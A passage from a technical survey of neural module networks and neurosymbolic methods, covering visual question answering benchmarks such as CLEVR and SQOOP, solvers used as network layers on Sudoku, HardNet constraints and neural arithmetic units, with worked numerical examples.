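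Suppose the picture is a three-by-three grid with a red square in the top middle cell, a blue circle in the centre and a red triangle at the bottom right. The modules pass one another heat maps, which give every region of the picture a number. With invented numbers, the maps might look like this:

| Module | Input | Top middle | Centre | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find(red) | The picture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
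| find(circle) | The picture | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| shift(above) | Map from find(circle) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| and | Maps from find(red) and shift(above) | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The answering module takes the last map as input and outputs yes because one region still has a high value. If the only circle were in the top row, shift(above) would have no cell to move the peak to, so the last map would be close to zero everywhere and the answer would be no.

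Training uses only pictures, questions and answers. The find(red) module is given no labels for red things, and its starting weights are not those of a colour detector. Its name only means that the same weights are used for every question containing the word "red". Looking for red things is the simplest behaviour that works for all of those questions. Since the parser fixes the layout beforehand, the assembled network is differentiable, and backpropagation trains all its modules together.

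Andreas and colleagues tested this on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes-or-no questions with 64 simple pictures for each. The module network answered 90.6% correctly. A standard network that processed the whole picture and the whole question got 65.3%, barely more than the 63.0% from always giving the more common answer. A module network that had never trained on the longest questions, which need six modules, still got 89.7% of them right.

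On questions about photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a language network given only the question. Many answers are easy to guess without the picture. For example, "brown" is usually right for the colour of a bear. Combining the modules with a language network raised the score to 54.8%, about one point more than an existing network without modules. The parser caused some of the trouble, for instance by reducing "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely). The photograph questions also made little use of the modules, as no layout had more than four.

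### Learning to write the layout

CLEVR is a harder test of multi-step questions. It has 100,000 computer-drawn pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and about 850,000 questions that a program generated from 90 templates. A typical question asks for the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal object that is to the left of a large sphere. Each question comes with the program that generated it, which can serve as a correct layout. People answer 92.6% of the questions correctly.

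The grammar parser fails on such long questions. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, replaced it with a network that reads the question and writes out a layout one module at a time. The choice of a module is discrete, so it has no gradient. Their method instead samples a layout l for the question q, measures the loss L of the resulting answer, and uses

(L − b) ∇ log p(l | q)

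as the gradient for the layout network, where b is a running average of recent losses. If the average is 0.7 and the sampled layout gives 0.2, the factor is −0.5, and gradient descent makes that layout more likely. A layout with a loss above the average becomes less likely. The modules themselves train by ordinary backpropagation.

Trained from scratch, this network scored 69.0% on CLEVR and did no better than chance on questions asking whether two objects share a size, colour, material or shape. Training it first to copy layouts derived from CLEVR's programs raised the score to 78.9%, and then letting it search for other layouts raised it to 83.7%. The search helped most on colour comparisons, raising accuracy from 52.5% to 82.8%. The layouts derived by hand-written rules were evidently not the best ones for these modules.

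Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) reduced the hand design further in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*. The designer supplies only a list of function names, and every module has the same general-purpose structure. They first trained the layout network on a small set of labelled programs, then trained the modules on the layouts it predicted, and finally trained both together on answers. With 18,000 labelled programs, at most 4% of the distinct programs in CLEVR, the model scored 95.4%, compared with 73.2% for the best general network they tested.

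After training only on short questions, this model answered 95.9% of short questions correctly but only 55.3% of long ones, whereas a general network answered 64.3% of the long ones correctly. The layout network had learned to write short programs, and it left out steps that long questions needed. The SHAPES network had coped with longer questions because a hand-built parser wrote its layouts. Reusable modules help little if the part that arranges them has only learned to imitate familiar arrangements.

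### Replacing the modules with ordinary code

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses hand-written modules. A perception network turns the picture into a table listing each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. A second network turns the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the table. The perception network learned from 4,000 pictures with every object fully labelled. The question network learned from 270 labelled programs, three for each template, and then from answers alone. The system scored 99.8%, but only 89.5% with two programs per template and 74.4% with one.

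Fixed code also makes it harder to get the right answer with a wrong program, because code that counts or filters can't adapt to the program the way learned modules can. Yi and colleagues found that the network with learned modules recovered only about half of the true programs after training on 9,000 labelled ones, and that it tended to write long wrong programs that still led to the right answer.

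*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for labelled programs and object attributes. The system represents each concept, such as "red", as a learned vector, and the probability that an object is red depends on how close the object's colour vector is to it. Suppose three objects have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of being red, and 0.95, 0.1 and 0.9 of being cubes. To filter for red cubes, the code takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each object, giving 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their sum, 1.1, estimates how many red cubes there are, and their maximum, 0.9, estimates the probability that there is one. Both operations pass gradients back to the vectors, so training can correct the vector for "red" when the count is wrong.

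The system scored 98.9% after training on 5,000 pictures, less than a tenth of the usual number. With a tenth of the pictures, a strong module network that learns from labelled programs fell from 99.1% to 54.2%. MAC, a general network that repeats one attention-based unit and does not change its layout to suit the question, fell from 98.9% to 67.3%.

The object detector in Mao and colleagues' system had trained on 4,000 pictures with a box drawn around each object, so their description of the system as needing no annotations on images is not quite right. Training also had to start with simple questions about scenes with few objects. Without the gradual increase in objects, perception stayed close to random guessing, and without the gradual increase in question length, training did not converge. The designer also had to write the list of operations and specify which words name concepts.

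| System | Labelled programs | Other help | CLEVR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module network, layouts learned from answers | None | None | 69.0 |
| Module network, layouts copied and then improved | About 700,000 | None | 83.7 |
| Module network with general-purpose modules | 9,000 | None | 88.6 |
| The same | About 700,000 | None | 96.9 |
| Neural-Symbolic VQA | 270 | 4,000 fully labelled pictures | 99.8 |
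| Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | None | 4,000 pictures with boxed objects, ordered lessons | 98.9 |
| MAC (no layout) | None | None | 98.9 |

All of these models except the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner had the full set of training questions available.

The exact code doesn't improve perception. In one variant of CLEVR, training cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow and training cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan, and the test swaps the two palettes. Neural-Symbolic VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below several general networks, because its perception network had learned to identify shape from colour. Yi and colleagues fixed this by giving the shape recognizer a grey version of the picture, which raised accuracy on the swapped palettes to 98.4%. Building in the fact that shape doesn't depend on colour helped more here than building in exact code to run the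 program. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner scored 98.9% on the swapped palettes, but only with the parts that extract colour and shape already trained and frozen. When it learned them from the biased pictures, it also identified shape from colour.

### Free-form questions and photographs

Johnson and colleagues also asked crowd workers to write questions about CLEVR pictures that would be hard for a smart robot. Their module network answered 54.0% of these correctly. After further training on such questions, it reached 66.6%, compared with 57.6% for the best general network. Neural-Symbolic VQA reached 67.8% with 500 labelled programs, far fewer than the module network used, but more programs did not raise its score. Both systems had scored above 95% on CLEVR's generated questions.

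Part of the loss comes from the fixed list of operations. Johnson and colleagues give the example "What color is the object with a unique shape?", which needs a step that no module performs. Training on more such questions can't help if no layout the network can write includes that step. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding loops and if-then operations, which would let the network express any program but make the right one much harder to find.

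On photographs, layouts have made little difference to accuracy. Hu and colleagues scored 64.9% with learned layouts, against 64.7% for the winner of a 2016 competition using the same image features. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018) reports 65.5% for a softer kind of layout learned from answers alone and 66.0% when the model also had example layouts. On a revised set of questions, the example layouts made no real difference (64.1% without them, 64.0% with them), which the paper attributes to the questions testing recognition more than multi-step reasoning. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner also only matched general networks on photographs.

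General networks have since caught up on CLEVR as well. *A Concept-Centric Approach to Multi-Modality Learning* (2024) lists MDETR, a transformer, at 99.7% and Neural-Symbolic VQA at 99.8%. *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a newer neurosymbolic system, also scores 99.7%. Both approaches were within half a point of perfect by 2024, so CLEVR accuracy gives no reason to prefer a designed layout. The general vision-language models of 2026 are far larger than any of these networks and are pretrained on huge collections of ordinary pictures and text. A designed layout could still help with combinations missing from the training data, but this is hard to check when nobody outside the company can list what a model was trained on. The clearest evidence comes from small experiments in which the researchers control every question the model sees.

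### SQOOP: one partner per object

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, built such an experiment, called SQOOP. Each picture shows five letters or digits at random positions. Each question names two objects and a relation, such as "A left of B", and the answer is yes or no. There are 36 objects and 4 relations (left of, right of, above and below), and no object is paired with itself, which makes 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. Both named objects always appear in the picture. When the answer to "A left of B" is no, the picture also contains another object that A is left of, and another that is left of B, so a model can't succeed by checking only one of the named objects.

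In the hardest split, each object has only one partner in the training questions where it comes first. If A's partner is B, training includes "A left of B" and "A above B" but never "A left of C". Training covers 36 × 4 = 144 questions and the test covers the other 4,896. Easier splits give each object 2, 4, 8 or 18 partners. All the splits have about a million training examples, so they differ only in the variety of questions.

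The module networks in this experiment have three modules, one for each word of the question. In the tree layout, two modules each receive the picture and the name of one object, and the third combines their outputs using the relation. In the chain layout, the picture goes through the first object's module, then the second object's, then the relation's.

The tree answered almost every test question correctly, even in the hardest split. The chain was barely above chance in that split and still did badly with 18 partners per object. Of the general networks Bahdanau and colleagues also tested, MAC got 13.7% of questions wrong in the hardest split, and FiLM, an image network that uses the question to rescale its layers, got 34.7% wrong. Two others could not learn the task in any split.

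When training covered all 5,040 questions, the chain learned them with little difficulty, and MAC and FiLM were wrong on less than 1%. These models could represent a good solution, but training on a narrow set of questions led them to a different one, probably because the first object's name predicts the second in the hardest split. The chain's second module works on a picture that the first has already processed, so it can learn a rule that works only for that pair. In the tree, the second object's module never receives the first object's name, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to find its own object in any picture. This is a small example of algorithmic alignment, in which each module matches one simple step.

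Five chains trained in the same way gave nearly unrelated answers to the test questions, as one would expect if the training data did not determine what to do with new pairs. A chain whose modules all also received the original picture did much better and came close to the general networks, but was still far behind the tree. MAC's results also varied a lot between runs. In 3 of 15 runs it got only about 0.5% of the questions wrong, and in those runs one of its units had come to attend strongly to the first object's name and another to the second's, so training had produced a structure similar to the tree.

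### Trying to learn the layout

A designer who knows that the tree is right has already solved much of the problem, so Bahdanau and colleagues tested whether training could choose it. Their model runs both layouts and mixes their answers:

P(answer) = P(tree) × P(answer from tree) + P(chain) × P(answer from chain).

Training adjusts P(tree) along with the modules. The table gives the test error in per cent, with the final value of P(tree) in parentheses. It covers modules with separate weights for every word and modules that share most of their weights across words, where the word only rescales the activity inside the module.

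| Starting P(tree) | 1 partner, separate weights | 1 partner, shared weights | 18 partners, separate weights | 18 partners, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.9 (0.08) | 47.5 (0.00) | 4.0 (0.59) | 5.1 (0.02) |
| 0.5 | 1.6 (0.56) | 0.8 (0.94) | 0.2 (0.99) | 0.2 (1.00) |
| 0.9 | 0.2 (0.96) | 0.4 (1.00) | 0.1 (1.00) | 0.1 (1.00) |

In the hardest split, a model that started with P(tree) at 10% never learned to use the tree layout, and one that started at 90% kept it. The mixing formula helps to explain this, because the derivative of P(answer) with respect to P(tree) is the difference between the two layouts' probabilities for the correct answer. Once both layouts fit the training questions, that difference is close to zero and training barely changes P(tree), even though one of the layouts will fail on almost every new pair.

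The model could reach 1.6% error without settling on a layout (its final P(tree) was 0.56) because its answer mixes the outputs of both layouts. If the tree gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the chain gives it 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.56 × 0.99 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.77, which is enough to answer correctly. The average loss would then be about 0.26, close to the 0.27 that Bahdanau and colleagues measured.

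They also fixed the tree and let each module learn which words of the question to attend to. With one partner per object, the error averaged 27.2% and varied widely between runs. With two partners it was 2.8%, and nine of the ten runs were almost perfect. With 18 partners it was 0.2%. To explain the failures, they scored how cleanly the two object modules divided the objects between them. The score ignores each module's attention to the relation and rescales its attention to the two names so that it sums to 1. Each name then gets the larger of the two modules' weights on it, and the overall score is the smaller of the two results. Suppose one module gives the first name a weight of 0.5, the second name 0.1 and the relation 0.4, while the other gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The first name scores 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and the second 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the overall score is 0.75. If both modules attend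 only to the first name, it is 0. With one partner per object, runs with low error tended to have high scores, but with two partners many runs did well at scores of about 0.6.

When a learned part replaces a designed one, the training data therefore has to provide what the designer had built in. In the hardest split, the questions don't contain the information needed to choose the tree or divide up the words, so the designer has to supply it. Pairing each object with a second partner provided most of what learned attention lacked, and this may be easier than designing the network by hand.

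The search for a layout was unusually easy on SQOOP because there were only two candidates and the right one started with a probability of at least 10%. CLEVR, by contrast, has about 450,000 distinct programs. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner learned CLEVR's programs from answers, but its operations had fixed meanings, so a wrong program that gave the right answer for one picture would usually give a wrong answer for another. If the modules are learned too, they can change to suit the wrong program.

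### How finely to divide the work

Even with the correct layout, a designer must still choose how much each module should do. The two kinds of module in the SQOOP table are the extremes, a separate network for every word and a single network for all words. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, tested designs in between, with one module for all colours, another for all shapes and so on. They gave every model the correct layout and trained it on handwritten digits in various colours, sizes and lighting conditions, using only some of the 450 possible combinations. The intermediate designs did best on new combinations, with gaps between designs of up to about 15 percentage points. How the modules were divided mattered most in the first layers that process the image, which earlier module networks had nearly always shared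 between all tasks. Training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve the results.

They also made SQOOP harder by showing only the two objects in the question, so that in training each object always appeared with the same partner. The tree's accuracy had been almost perfect with five objects per picture, but it fell to 84% with one shared module and 88.5% with separate ones. In the tree layout, a module can't read the other object's name, but it can still see that object in the picture.

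On the CLEVR variant with swapped palettes, giving each group of tasks its own image layers raised accuracy from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy on questions asking for an object's shape rose from 40% to 52%, which is still poor. Yi and colleagues had achieved far better results using greyscale images, though their perception network also had labels for every object.

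Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, examine mathematically when modules come to specialize. They use networks without nonlinear units, for which they can calculate the whole course of training. A small version of their task has eight objects, one for each combination of three binary features, such as large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. Each object also has a unique identifier. Part of the correct output depends only on the features, and part is unique to each object.

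A module that receives only the features and produces only the output that depends on them needs just three examples, provided none can be calculated from the others. Three examples drawn at random meet this condition 57% of the time, and four examples include three that meet it 91% of the time. A network that also has to handle the identifiers needs all eight examples, because one object's identifier gives no information about another's.

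Jarvis and colleagues prove that an ordinary network trained by gradient descent on any task of this family always mixes the two parts, even though a solution exists that separates them. Using separate modules for the two kinds of output helps somewhat, but a module that still receives the identifiers will use them. Only completely separating both the inputs and the outputs produces a module that relies on the features alone. In a more realistic setting, a module meant to detect red may learn to detect Ferrari badges if most red things in its training pictures are Ferraris.

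The researchers tested the idea on a standard image network that was shown three handwritten digits side by side. It had to report each digit separately and also pick the whole number from a list of 1,000. When the two tasks shared layers, picking the whole number interfered with reading the digits. With separate layers for each task, the network read the digits in new pictures with almost no error. The researchers knew in advance which outputs belonged together. How a network could learn such a division on its own is still an open question.

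## Constraint solvers and exact arithmetic as network layers

An ordinary layer computes its output with a fixed formula. A designer can instead define the output as the solution to a problem, such as finding the shortest route across a map or the values that best fit a set of rules. The layer then contains a solver, and training adjusts the problem the solver receives.

Sudoku is the usual test. The player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A program that contains these rules can solve any puzzle exactly, so researchers withhold them, and the model has to learn them from unsolved grids and their solutions alone. Most models represent a grid as 729 yes-or-no variables, one for each possible digit in each of the 81 cells. Accuracy is the share of test grids with every cell right.

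### A quadratic program as a layer

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a layer that solves a quadratic program. It finds the numbers z that

minimize ½zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

Q and q define the objective that z minimizes, and A, b, G and h define the constraints that z must satisfy. A designer can fix any of these quantities, train them like ordinary weights, or have the previous layer compute them from the input.

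Training needs the derivative of the solution with respect to these quantities. OptNet gets it by differentiating the conditions that hold at the best solution. Suppose the problem is to minimize ½(z − p)² subject to z ≤ h, so that z should be as close to p as the limit h allows. At the solution there is a number λ ≥ 0, which measures how hard the limit pushes back, and

z − p + λ = 0 and λ(z − h) = 0.

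With p = 3 and h = 2, the solution is z = 2 and λ = 1. Small changes then have to satisfy

dz − dp + dλ = 0 and (z − h)dλ + λ(dz − dh) = 0.

Since z − h = 0, the second equation gives dz = dh. Raising the limit by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, and small changes to p have no effect. When p = 1, the limit has no effect, so the solution is z = 1 and λ = 0, and the same equations give dz = dp. A larger program gives a larger system of linear equations, but the solver has already done most of the computation for that system while finding the solution, so the gradient takes almost no extra computation.

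Amos and Kolter tested the OptNet layer on 4×4 Sudoku. They fixed the form of the quadratic program, with a small Q and nonnegative variables, and used the given digits as q. The layer had to learn the equality constraints, and it found most of the correct ones within three passes through 9,000 puzzles. In a later comparison on the same small puzzles, OptNet solved essentially every test grid, while an ordinary convolutional network solved 93%.

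OptNet made little progress on full Sudoku after a few days of training. Solving time grows with the cube of the number of variables, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at about 1,000. Training is also delicate because many settings of A and b describe the same problem, since doubling both sides of an equation changes nothing. Newer solvers have eased the difficulty. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) sets up the full 729-variable puzzle as a program with learned constraints. *ODYN* (2026) reports learning Sudoku from far fewer than 9,000 puzzles, with no invalid grids except in one set-up that used low-precision arithmetic.

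The *OptNet* paper also shows how much a good starting point can matter. The task was to remove noise from signals made of flat steps. The standard method, which penalizes differences between neighbouring values, had a test error of 16.5, and an ordinary network had 29.8. An OptNet layer that learned the penalty from a random start did worst, at 53.3. A layer that started from the standard penalty and adjusted it during training did best, at 14.4. KBANN's networks had similarly benefited from having rules in their starting weights.

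### A layer that learns logical rules

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) used a solver for logical rules instead. A satisfiability problem consists of clauses, each joining variables or their negations with "or". For example, the rule that two cells in a row can't both be 5 becomes "cell 1 is not 5, or cell 2 is not 5". MAXSAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

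Such an assignment is discrete and gives no useful gradient, so SATNet replaces each variable with a high-dimensional unit vector and uses a fixed vector t to represent "true". If the angle between a variable's vector and t is θ, the variable is true with probability 1 − θ/π. This probability is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and one half when they are at right angles.

Each clause adds the squared length of a sum of arrows, times a scaling factor, to the quantity that the solver minimizes. For the clause above, the sum is −t − v₁ − v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the arrows for "cell 1 is 5" and "cell 2 is 5". If cell 1 is a 5, then v₁ = t, and the sum is shortest when v₂ = −t, so cell 2 is not a 5. If cell 1 is not a 5, then v₁ = −t, the first two terms cancel, and the length is 1 whatever v₂ is, so the clause correctly does not constrain cell 2.

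The coefficients in these sums are SATNet's trainable weights, so the layer learns the rules. The designer chooses how many clauses the layer can hold (600 for Sudoku) and how many extra variables it can use for intermediate results (300), but supplies nothing about rows, columns or boxes.

Wang and colleagues trained SATNet on 9,000 puzzles with about 36 filled cells each. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on 1,000 new puzzles and that of two convolutional networks, one of which also received a map of the cells to fill in.

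| Model | Given digits | Given digits, shuffled | Images of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional network with map | 15.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| SATNet | 98.3 | 98.3 | 63.2 |

The shuffled version reorders the 729 variables the same way for every puzzle. This destroys the layout that a convolutional network relies on but preserves the logical relations.

The 98.3% applies to fairly easy puzzles. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* that SATNet solved 86% of puzzles with 17 filled cells, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. SATNet also doesn't guarantee a valid grid, because it learns the rules only approximately and then solves the resulting problem approximately.

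### Leaked digit labels

SATNet's 63.2% accuracy on Sudoku puzzles given as images attracted the most attention, because the model seemed to have learned both to read digits and to play Sudoku from solved puzzles alone. Chang, Flokas and colleagues (*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, 2023) found that the training code had been giving the model the digits' labels.

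SATNet outputs a complete grid, copying the given cells from its input, and the loss compared this whole grid with the solution. If the input is digits, the copied cells are always right and add nothing to the loss. If the input is images, the loss on the copied cells measures how well the digit recognizer has read them, so each puzzle supplied about 36 labelled digit images. When Chang and colleagues counted only the empty cells in the loss, accuracy fell to 0% on images but stayed at 97.6% when the input was digits.

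Even with the leaked labels, 8 of their 10 runs failed completely. In the two that succeeded, the recognizer first learned to read digits, and the solver layer then learned Sudoku. A designer who has the labels would do better to train the recognizer separately. Topan, Rolnick and Si later traced the failed runs to a bug in the gradient code and to how the labels reached the recognizer (*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, 2021). After they fixed both, SATNet reliably solved about 66% of the image puzzles, still using the leaked labels.

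Topan and colleagues also removed the need for labels on the digit images. They first sorted the images into nine groups by appearance, without knowing which digit each group showed. SATNet can learn the rules with any names for the digits, because renaming them consistently turns one valid grid into another. The labels of the empty cells then determine which digit each group shows. For example, if eight images in a row come from eight different groups and the label of the empty cell is 7, the ninth group must be the 7s. The model learned this matching together with the rules, using a loss that is lowest when the output equals the label up to a renaming. It solved 64.8% of the puzzles.

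This remedy requires images that form clearly separate groups. It worked only when the grouping was at least about 88% accurate, and the grouping method missed that threshold in 4 of 10 runs. The designer also has to know in advance that there are nine symbols.

Wang and colleagues had estimated that no model with their digit recognizer could solve more than about 75% of the image puzzles. The recognizer reads 99.2% of digits correctly, and a puzzle has 36.2 given digits on average, so the chance of reading them all correctly is about 0.992^36.2, or 75%. The estimate assumes that a single misread digit ruins the puzzle, but a good solver can sometimes correct the mistake, for example when the recognizer reports two 4s in the same row. SATNet could rarely do so. When Topan and colleagues changed one given digit in each puzzle, its accuracy dropped from 96.6% to 3.2% on the grids that still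 had a solution, and to zero on the others.

### Solvers that stay unchanged

OptNet and SATNet both solve a smooth version of a problem whose true answer is discrete. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, found a way to train a network through an ordinary solver without changing it. The solver receives a list of costs w and returns the choice y with the lowest total cost w·y. For the gradient, the method calls the solver a second time with altered costs:

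w′ = w + λ dL/dy, y′ = solver(w′), gradient = (y′ − y)/λ.

Here L is the loss and λ is a number the designer sets. Suppose route A has a predicted cost of 2, route B has a predicted cost of 3, and the correct answer is B. The solver picks A, so y = (1, 0). If the loss counts wrong choices, dL/dy = (1, −1). With λ = 1 the altered costs are (3, 2), the solver picks B, and the gradient is (−1, 1). Gradient descent then raises A's cost and lowers B's, as it should. With λ = 0.2 the altered costs are (2.2, 2.8), the solver still picks A, and the gradient is zero. A larger λ gives a useful gradient more often but follows the original problem less closely. Vlastelica and colleagues used values of about 10 to 20.

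In one of their tasks, the input is an image of a Warcraft map, and the label marks the lowest-cost path from one corner to the other. A network assigns a cost to every tile, and Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the path. The designer supplies the grid, the two endpoints and the algorithm, and the network learns the cost of each kind of terrain. Every output is a connected path, which the semantic loss could not guarantee.

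This design does not learn the solver's constraints. A Sudoku version would contain the rules from the start and only have to learn to read the images. The training time also depends on the solver, which runs twice for every example. Defresne and colleagues report that an earlier method, which learned the rules of Sudoku with an exact solver in the training loop, solved every hard test puzzle after training on only 1,000 puzzles, but the training took more than 50 hours.

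### Learning the rules without running the solver

Defresne and colleagues removed the solver from training. Their Sudoku model has one variable for each cell, with nine possible values. A network with about 22,000 parameters receives the coordinates of two cells and outputs a 9×9 table with a penalty for each pair of digits the cells could hold. For two cells in the same row, the table should penalize only equal digits. After training, an exact solver uses the tables to find the grid that contains the given digits and has the lowest total penalty.

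To train the network, the method takes a solved grid and predicts each cell from all the others. The probability that cell i holds the digit v is proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ cost of v in cell i together with the digit in cell j).

This needs no search, because every other cell is already known. But in this simple form the method solved no test puzzles. Once the network has learned the rule for rows, it can predict every cell from the other eight digits in its row. The loss is then close to zero, so the network gets no signal to learn the rules for columns and boxes, which the solver needs to fill a nearly empty grid.

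The remedy is to ignore ten randomly chosen cells in each prediction. About two times in three, these include at least one of the eight other cells in the predicted cell's row. The rest of the row then leaves more than one possibility, so the network has to use the column or the box. With this new loss, which Defresne and colleagues call E-PLL, the model learned from 100 solved grids in about four minutes and then solved all 1,000 test puzzles with 17 filled cells.

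The learned cost tables can be checked directly, whereas a test set can't cover every puzzle. Defresne and colleagues turned the costs into strict prohibitions and found exactly 810, one for each pair of cells that share a row, column or box. The model has therefore learned the rules of Sudoku, and with an exact solver it will solve any puzzle.

The method also worked on images without leaked labels, where it solved 92% to 93% of the puzzles. Its digit recognizer was 98.8% accurate and read every digit correctly in only about 70% of the grids. The solver corrected many of the other grids, because their misread digits broke the rules. Training on images does need the solver, which fills in the unlabelled cells.

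The designer has to know that the rules involve pairs of cells and that cell coordinates are the relevant information. The solver must be the last step of the model, so its output can't feed further layers. The method has also been applied to protein design, which means choosing a sequence of amino acids to fit a given shape. On a set of small proteins, it recovered 33.0% of the natural sequence, compared with 17.9% for an established physics-based score.

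### Small recurrent networks without the rules

Other researchers train a network to fill in the grid without a solver. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) has 27 million parameters and refines its answer by repeatedly applying two modules, one of which updates more often than the other. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly applies one small network with 5 to 7 million parameters. Both models were trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of puzzles chosen for how much trial and error they require. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 55% of the test puzzles, and the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87%.

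The table compares these models with the others that Defresne and colleagues list. The recurrent relational network passes messages between cells that share a row, column or box, so its designers supplied that part of the rules. The recurrent transformer and the diffusion model are general networks that improve the whole grid over several steps.

| System | Training puzzles | Filled cells in test puzzles | Solved (%) |
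|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 9,000 | 17 | 86 |
| Recurrent relational network | 180,000 | 17 | 96.6 |
| Recurrent transformer | 180,000 | 17 | 96.7 |
| Recurrent transformer | 9,000 | 17 | 76–78 |
| Diffusion model | 100,000 | 34 on average | 99–100 |
| Diffusion model | 100,000 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 1,000, in about 1,000 versions each | 25 on average | 55 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | The same | 25 on average | 87 |
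| E-PLL with an exact solver | 100 | 17 | 100 |
| E-PLL with an exact solver | 10, in 100 versions each | 25 on average | 100 |

The recursive models' training data reflected some knowledge of the rules. The extra versions of each puzzle came from changes that keep a grid valid, such as renaming the digits or swapping two rows that cross the same boxes. Choosing these changes requires knowing the rules, because other changes, such as swapping the first row with the fourth, would usually repeat digits within a box. E-PLL used the same procedure on this collection, but with a hundredth of the puzzles and a tenth as many versions of each.

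Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, put the rules into the training signal instead. They trained a diffusion model on solved puzzles, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct grid and 0 for any other. The first stage barely penalizes a grid with one wrong cell, whereas in the second stage that grid earns no reward. The finished model runs without a solver, so nothing guarantees that its grids are valid.

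Defresne and colleagues attribute the gap in data to what each model has to learn. Transformers also compare pairs of cells and receive their positions, so these biases can't explain it. But a network without a solver has to learn both the rules and how to search with them, while a network with a solver only has to learn the rules, which leaves far fewer possibilities to choose among. The paper's counts are wrong, but the correct ones support this argument more strongly. There are 3,240 pairs of cells and 81 pairs of digits for each, which gives 2^(81 × 3,240) possible sets of pairwise rules, a number with about 79,000 digits. The number of functions from unsolved grids to solved ones has more than 10^82 digits.

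A network that runs for a fixed number of steps is also limited in what it can compute. *A computational perspective on neural-symbolic integration* argues that some inputs to a hard problem will always need more steps than the network performs. Repeating a small network, as the recursive models do, raises this limit but does not remove it. An exact solver has no such limit, but it can take exponentially long on the hardest puzzles.

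### Guaranteed constraints at little cost

For some constraints, a simple formula can replace the solver. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, add a last step that moves a network's output to a point that satisfies the constraints. For a single constraint a·y ≤ b, the step is

y = f − a · max(0, a·f − b) / ‖a‖²,

where f is the network's output. The vector a and the limit b can depend on the input. Suppose the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. If the network outputs (3, 5), then a·f = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, and the step subtracts (−1, 1) to give (4, 4). An output that already satisfies the constraint does not change.

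With several constraints, bˡ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵘ, the formula becomes

y = f + A⁺[max(0, bˡ − Af) − max(0, Af − bᵘ)],

where A⁺ is a matrix for which AA⁺ is the identity. Multiplying both sides by A shows why it works. Each entry of Ay equals the corresponding entry of Af if that was within its limits, and the nearest limit if it was not. Correcting one constraint therefore can't break another.

A constraint like this removes functions from the hypothesis class, but Min and Azizan prove that the network can still approximate any function that obeys the constraint and that ordinary networks can approximate. The correction is at most a fixed multiple of the violation. The true function has no violation, so the network's violation is at most a fixed multiple of its error. If the network is close to the true function before the correction, it is therefore also close after it.

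In one test, a network learned a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then had to extend it to the range from −2 to 2 while staying out of certain regions. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty for entering those regions. The constraint also held outside the training range, where it supplied information that the data lacked.

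In a second test, a simulated vehicle had to reach its goal around two obstacles. The plain network had the lowest cost, 422, but broke the safety condition badly. A network with a penalty had a cost of 480 and still broke it slightly. HardNet never broke it and had a cost of 519. A conventional safe controller also never broke it, but its cost was 948. HardNet took 370 minutes to train, compared with 256 for the plain network.

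The theorem requires that the constraints be linear in the output, that some output satisfy them all, and that the rows of A be independent, so A can have at most as many rows as there are outputs. Min and Azizan extend the approach to other convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their members, but that version needs a solver again. Sudoku doesn't qualify, because the average of two different valid grids is not a valid grid. The theorem also assumes that the constraint is true. A wrong constraint, like a wrong symmetry, keeps the error from falling below some minimum.

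### Arithmetic inside a network

A designer can also build in the operation that produces an answer, such as addition or multiplication. An ordinary network can learn to multiply only within its training range. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, proposed a layer that can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For an input x, it computes

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)
a = Wx
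m = exp(W ln(|x| + ε))
g = σ(Gx)
y = g ⊙ a + (1 − g) ⊙ m.

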